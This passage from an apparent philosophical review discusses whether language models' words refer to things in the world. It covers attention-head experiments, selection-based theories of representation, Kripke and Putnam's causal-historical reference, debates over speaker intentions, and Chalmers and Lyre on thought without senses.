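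Transformers and a newer type of network called Mamba-2 learned to benefit from matching notes, but LSTMs hardly did. Early in training, a transformer's gain for a word depended increasingly on how often the word's two tokens had occurred near each other. This relationship later weakened while the gain kept growing, so co-occurrence counts can't fully explain what the transformers had learned.

Wu and colleagues traced the link to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. In a 12-layer transformer, about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the object in the note to the point where the network had to name it. Switching them off raised the average log loss on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off as many randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged, at 4.76. They found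 similar heads in networks that received photographs instead of notes.

In the version with notes, both tokens stand for words that people wrote down, so the experiment measures relational grounding. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to each other. The version with photographs measures sensorimotor grounding. Wu and colleagues also say that their interventions address Harnad's demand for a causal connection between symbols and the things they stand for. But the heads they switched off connect a word with the numbers that encode a photograph. The interventions didn't test the connection between those numbers and an actual book, which runs through a camera.

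### Information and selection

To explain referential grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories of how brain states come to represent things. On these theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying that information.

Cells in the visual part of the brain carry information about edges, but that alone doesn't make them represent edges. Every effect carries information about its causes, and the mud on a boot doesn't represent the field it came from. The system must also use the information, as in the exploitation condition that Williams applied to structural correspondences. But a representation can be wrong, and information and use alone don't explain how. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, edge cells respond where there is no edge. We can call this a mistake only if we can say what the cells are supposed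 to do.

The usual account of what something is supposed to do comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts helped past animals survive by pumping. Likewise, the function of edge cells is to detect edges, because evolution kept them for doing so. Learning can also give a state a function, if the state persists because it carried useful information.

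Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model can easily meet the information requirement. People write about things they have dealt with, so their text carries information about those things, and the model's states carry information about the text. This connection is indirect, but so are many of the connections between people and what they think about. Most people can think about enriched uranium, for example, though they have never been near it.

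Selection is harder to establish because a text-only model is trained to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that its states may acquire a further function, such as tracking facts, if this helps them perform their immediate one. They think the clearest case is training on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers about rivers and always choose the more accurate one, and training then makes the chosen answers more likely. A state that helps the model answer accurately will persist because it carries information about rivers. Its success depends on where the rivers flow, not just on what people usually write about them. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

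In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if such a minor stage of training made the difference between meaning and no meaning, since most of a model's abilities come from predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's abilities don't determine whether its states refer to anything. An impressive program might have no states that stand for things, even though simple animals do.

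That is a fair answer, but judges can still reward only what seems true to them, as in the Kraków example. Developers could avoid this problem by replacing the judges, for example with a program that rewards a model's written weather forecasts based on how well they match thermometer readings. The model would still read and write only text, but its success would depend on the actual temperature.

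### Whether prediction alone can select for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim, more tentatively, that in limited domains, training on next-token prediction alone can be enough for a model's states to refer to things. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can save resources by tracking the situation instead of memorising descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which developed an internal representation of the board because this helped it predict legal moves. They expect fewer such cases in ordinary language, because conversations, unlike games, don't have fixed rules.

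The taxi networks are a reason for caution, since they predicted legal turns well without learning a coherent map. Still, the history of a network's training text can settle which thing a state refers to when the network's structure fits more than one. Othello-GPT's activity fits the reflected board as well as the original one. But in its training games, "A1" named one particular corner, so a theory based on history can say that the network's state for A1 stands for that corner. For the version trained on random games, this would be a corner in a computer's record of the game, because nobody played those games on a physical board.

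The two weather diaries show both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Suppose we train one network on the honest diary and another on the liar's, and they end up exactly alike. After the word "wet", both networks are in the same state. Because the diaries were written differently, this state carries the information that it rained in the first network and that it was dry in the second.

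It is less clear that either state has the function of tracking the weather. Each diary always pairs the same word with the same weather, so a network that tracked only the last word would predict just as well. The weather explains why the diary is predictable, but the training doesn't favour a state that tracks the weather over one that tracks the word. The case for a weather-tracking function would be stronger if the network were also trained on cricket reports, insurance claims and letters about ruined picnics. A state that combined evidence from all of them could predict better than a record of any one word, and the weather would explain why that state was useful.

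A theory that bases reference on history allows two identical networks to differ in what their states refer to. If an untrained network happened to start with exactly the same weights as a fully trained model, it would give the same answers to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would still refer to nothing, because they have no history of carrying information or of selection. Anyone who thinks that identical networks must be alike in meaning has to reject this kind of theory.

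### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Neither is necessary if training on text and human preferences can provide such grounding. They discuss two systems to show that images and bodies aren't sufficient: CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions, and SayCan, which combines a language model with a robot.

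In SayCan, the language model breaks an instruction into steps, and other software moves the robot. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so connecting it to a robot doesn't change the functions of its states. RT-2 instead trains the model itself to control a robot, so its states could acquire functions that depend on success in the physical world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about CLIP is weaker. They doubt that its states have the function of tracking things in the world, because training rewards only correct matches between images and captions. But the training data include many photographs and captions about dogs, and a state that tracks whether there is a dog would help match them. If states in Othello-GPT can gain a function by making prediction more efficient, states in CLIP should be able to gain one by making matching more efficient.

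### Whether a model can borrow its contact with the world

Cojocariu (2023) gives a critical reply in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (the journal issue is dated 2023, though the article responds to a 2025 paper). Theories based on selection began with animals such as frogs. Frogs that snapped at shadows went hungry, so evolution kept frogs whose detectors responded to flies. The frog's own dealings with the world therefore determine which detectors survive. A language model's states survive if they help produce text that people approve of. Those people are in contact with the world, but the model receives only a score for its text. Cojocariu concludes that the model has no connection to the world of its own and only borrows one from the people who judge its text.

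Cojocariu also distinguishes a causal history with something from present contact with it. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's states for "fire", but no fire controls those states now. In one thought experiment, settlers take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon suggests deadly vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written on Mars.

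A state can indicate something even if its standard of success is borrowed. A sniffer dog looks for drugs because its handler rewards it with play. The dog doesn't care about drugs, and the handler alone sets the standard of success, yet the dog's response to the smell still indicates drugs. Unlike the model, the dog can smell the drugs, so the objection has to depend on the model's lack of contact. But people can think about uranium or Napoleon without present contact with either, so such contact can't be required for every state.

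The Mars example also doesn't show that the model's words refer to nothing. The model's advice is dangerous on Mars because it fits the air on Earth, where people wrote its training text. A settler who slept through the journey might make the same mistake on waking, and we wouldn't conclude that their word "outside" had never meant anything.

Cojocariu could require a system to have contact with only some of the things it refers to. People who think about uranium have handled other metals and felt heat, while a text-only model has no such experience to build on. This is close to Harnad's view that "zebra" can inherit its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes". But it's hard to see how handling other metals could connect someone's thoughts to uranium in particular. The more obvious connection is through the scientists who studied uranium and passed on the word.

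### Words with a history

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the idea with a student called Luke, who reads that someone named Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete and messages a friend to say so. Luke had never heard of Peano before, and it was actually Kurt Gödel who proved it. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, but his message still says something false about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

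Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they are wrong, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. They rely on others who know the difference. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were talking about different liquids because their words had different histories.

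Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like Luke's sentence, the trail wouldn't refer to Peano. Whether a model's output is more like the trail or the message depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. On this view, it doesn't matter that the model has received only text, because the words in the text have histories that can determine what they refer to, even if the model has no access to those histories.

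This avoids the problem that structure fits too many things, because the model doesn't have to work out the right referents from the structure. It also distinguishes the two octopuses. If they can borrow words, "coconut" refers to a fruit when the first octopus uses it and to an object in a game when the second does. Bender and Koller could still be right that neither octopus can learn whether it is talking about the fruit or the game object. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer, not that the model can identify what they refer to.

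Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging messages. If Izzy learned to write fluently, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano. But we may accept this because Izzy is a person who writes "Get me out of here!" and we assume that he means it. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a language model belongs to a linguistic community. They think models could meet a requirement to draw suitable inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but a requirement to have intentions is harder to meet.

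### Whether the speaker has to intend it

Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this point to answer Mandelkern and Linzen. They argue that a word's history passes on its reference only to a speaker who intends to defer to earlier users, and that language models can't have such intentions.

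They also think a speaker needs more specific intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, so her intention seems to determine what the word means. Both meanings have long histories, so the word's history doesn't determine which one applies. Names have the same problem, since millions of people are called Muhammad.

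The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require don't have to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept leads her to speak. They argue that language models have nothing like these intentions. The tokens a model receives often don't match meaningful units of language, and it is trained only to predict the next one. The same type of network could process protein sequences without any sign that its input wasn't language. They also say that a model always encodes "bat" as the same vector, so the vector can't determine which meaning is intended.

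Language models compute vectors that depend on the context, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, so the claim about a single vector is wrong for these models. A token starts with the same vector each time, but the vector for "bat" can then change depending on whether the sentence is about a cave or a cricket match. Researchers could edit the vector from the cricket sense to the animal sense and check whether the model starts writing about wings instead of handles. If it did, the model would have something similar to Sita's two concepts.

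Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these vectors are still only about patterns of tokens. But they describe implicit intentions as connections between internal representations and behaviour. If selection connected the vectors to animals and sports equipment, and the vectors then determined the model's words, it would be hard to deny that the model had an implicit intention. So their argument depends on the selection theory being wrong about language models.

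Mandelkern and Linzen reject some stronger requirements on speakers' intentions. Luke doesn't have to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, because that intention would make him refer to Gödel. Speakers also don't have to think about linguistic communities, since children use names without doing so. An implicit tendency to follow the community's use may be enough, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model has one.

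Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that using language does not require communicative intentions. A judge's "I hereby sentence you" depends more on the judge's role than on private intentions. If someone absentmindedly scribbles "It's raining", a passer-by can still use the note to decide whether to take an umbrella. These examples are more effective against Grice's theory, on which speakers intend their audience to recognise their intentions, than against the simpler intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. Leighton also argues that anyone who relies on causal history needs to explain how a connection to the world survives as it passes from people who perceive things to their text, and then to a model trained on statistics of that text.

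If a model's output is meaningless, we need to explain why it seems meaningful and is so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we treat it as if a competent speaker had written it, and give it what they call "ersatz meaning". When a model answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", we take the word to mean the animal because that interpretation is the most likely to teach us something. This explains how we choose an interpretation, but not why the chosen one is so often true. The ants' trail could state a fact about bats only by luck, whereas a model's answer can be right because people studied bats and wrote down what they found.

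### Thought without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) disputes the claim that a text-only model can't think because it has no senses. Some people infer from this claim that such a model can't refer to anything. Chalmers describes a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images, but can do arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes. The description seems coherent, and he argues that we should therefore accept that such a being is possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out.

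The theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations would rule it out. This theory is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers finds the same weakness in theories that tie thought to the body, action or the environment. They make a good case that some thoughts depend on these things, but not that all do.

Examples from arithmetic can't show that the being could think about coconuts, and Chalmers accepts that there are limits to what it could think about. Without any input, it could think about numbers and itself, and suppose that something causes its thoughts. But it arguably couldn't think about water or Barack Obama, because it would have no connection to them. If it could also exchange text, it could learn the name "Obama" from sentences about the president and start to think about him, as newspaper readers do. A physically identical being on Twin Earth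 would use "water" to refer to XYZ, the substance that takes water's place there. Neither being would fully grasp what "red" means to someone who can see. On this view, a being can think without senses, but it needs a community to connect many of its thoughts to the world. Chalmers claims only that language models' lack of senses doesn't show that they can't think, not that they can.

*Understanding AI* (Lyre, 2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree and divides it into three kinds. Functional grounding comes from a state's role in a system, just as a chess bishop is defined by moving diagonally. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding comes from contact with things. Lyre thinks that language models have a reasonable amount of functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding, and that they already understand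 language in an elementary sense.

Functional grounding is close to conceptual role, so it doesn't determine which things in the world a model's states refer to. Lyre bases indirect causal grounding largely on evidence that language models contain world models, but a resemblance to the world isn't a causal connection to it. A network that matched a trained model by coincidence would contain an equally good world model without any causal grounding. The causal connection has to come from the people who wrote the text.

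To show how grounding can increase gradually, Lyre imagines Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, newspapers, a radio and a telephone, but no pictures. He is in roughly the same position as a language model. We could give him pictures and video, then let him see the world directly, and finally let him move around in it. His contact with the world becomes more direct at each step, but his ability to refer to things may not increase in the same way. Luke needed only one false sentence to refer to Peano. Sight and movement would let Papageno recognise things and check what he has read, but that is different from making him able to talk about them.

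The best argument for requiring perception or action is that they let a speaker correct mistakes by checking the things themselves. Someone who misuses "beech" can examine a beech and discover the error, while a text-only model can find only conflicts between pieces of text. As Cojocariu points out, a child who learns "cat" has already watched and touched cats, so the word can attach to an existing connection. A text-only model has no such connection for its words to attach to.

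Somebody in the community must have had this kind of contact, or others would have nothing to borrow, but it's harder to show that every speaker needs it. Peano died in 1932, so Luke can correct his mistake only by reading or listening to someone else. Seeing beeches would help him recognise them, and seeing colours would give him a fuller grasp of "red", but neither would make his use of "Peano" refer to Peano any more than it already does.
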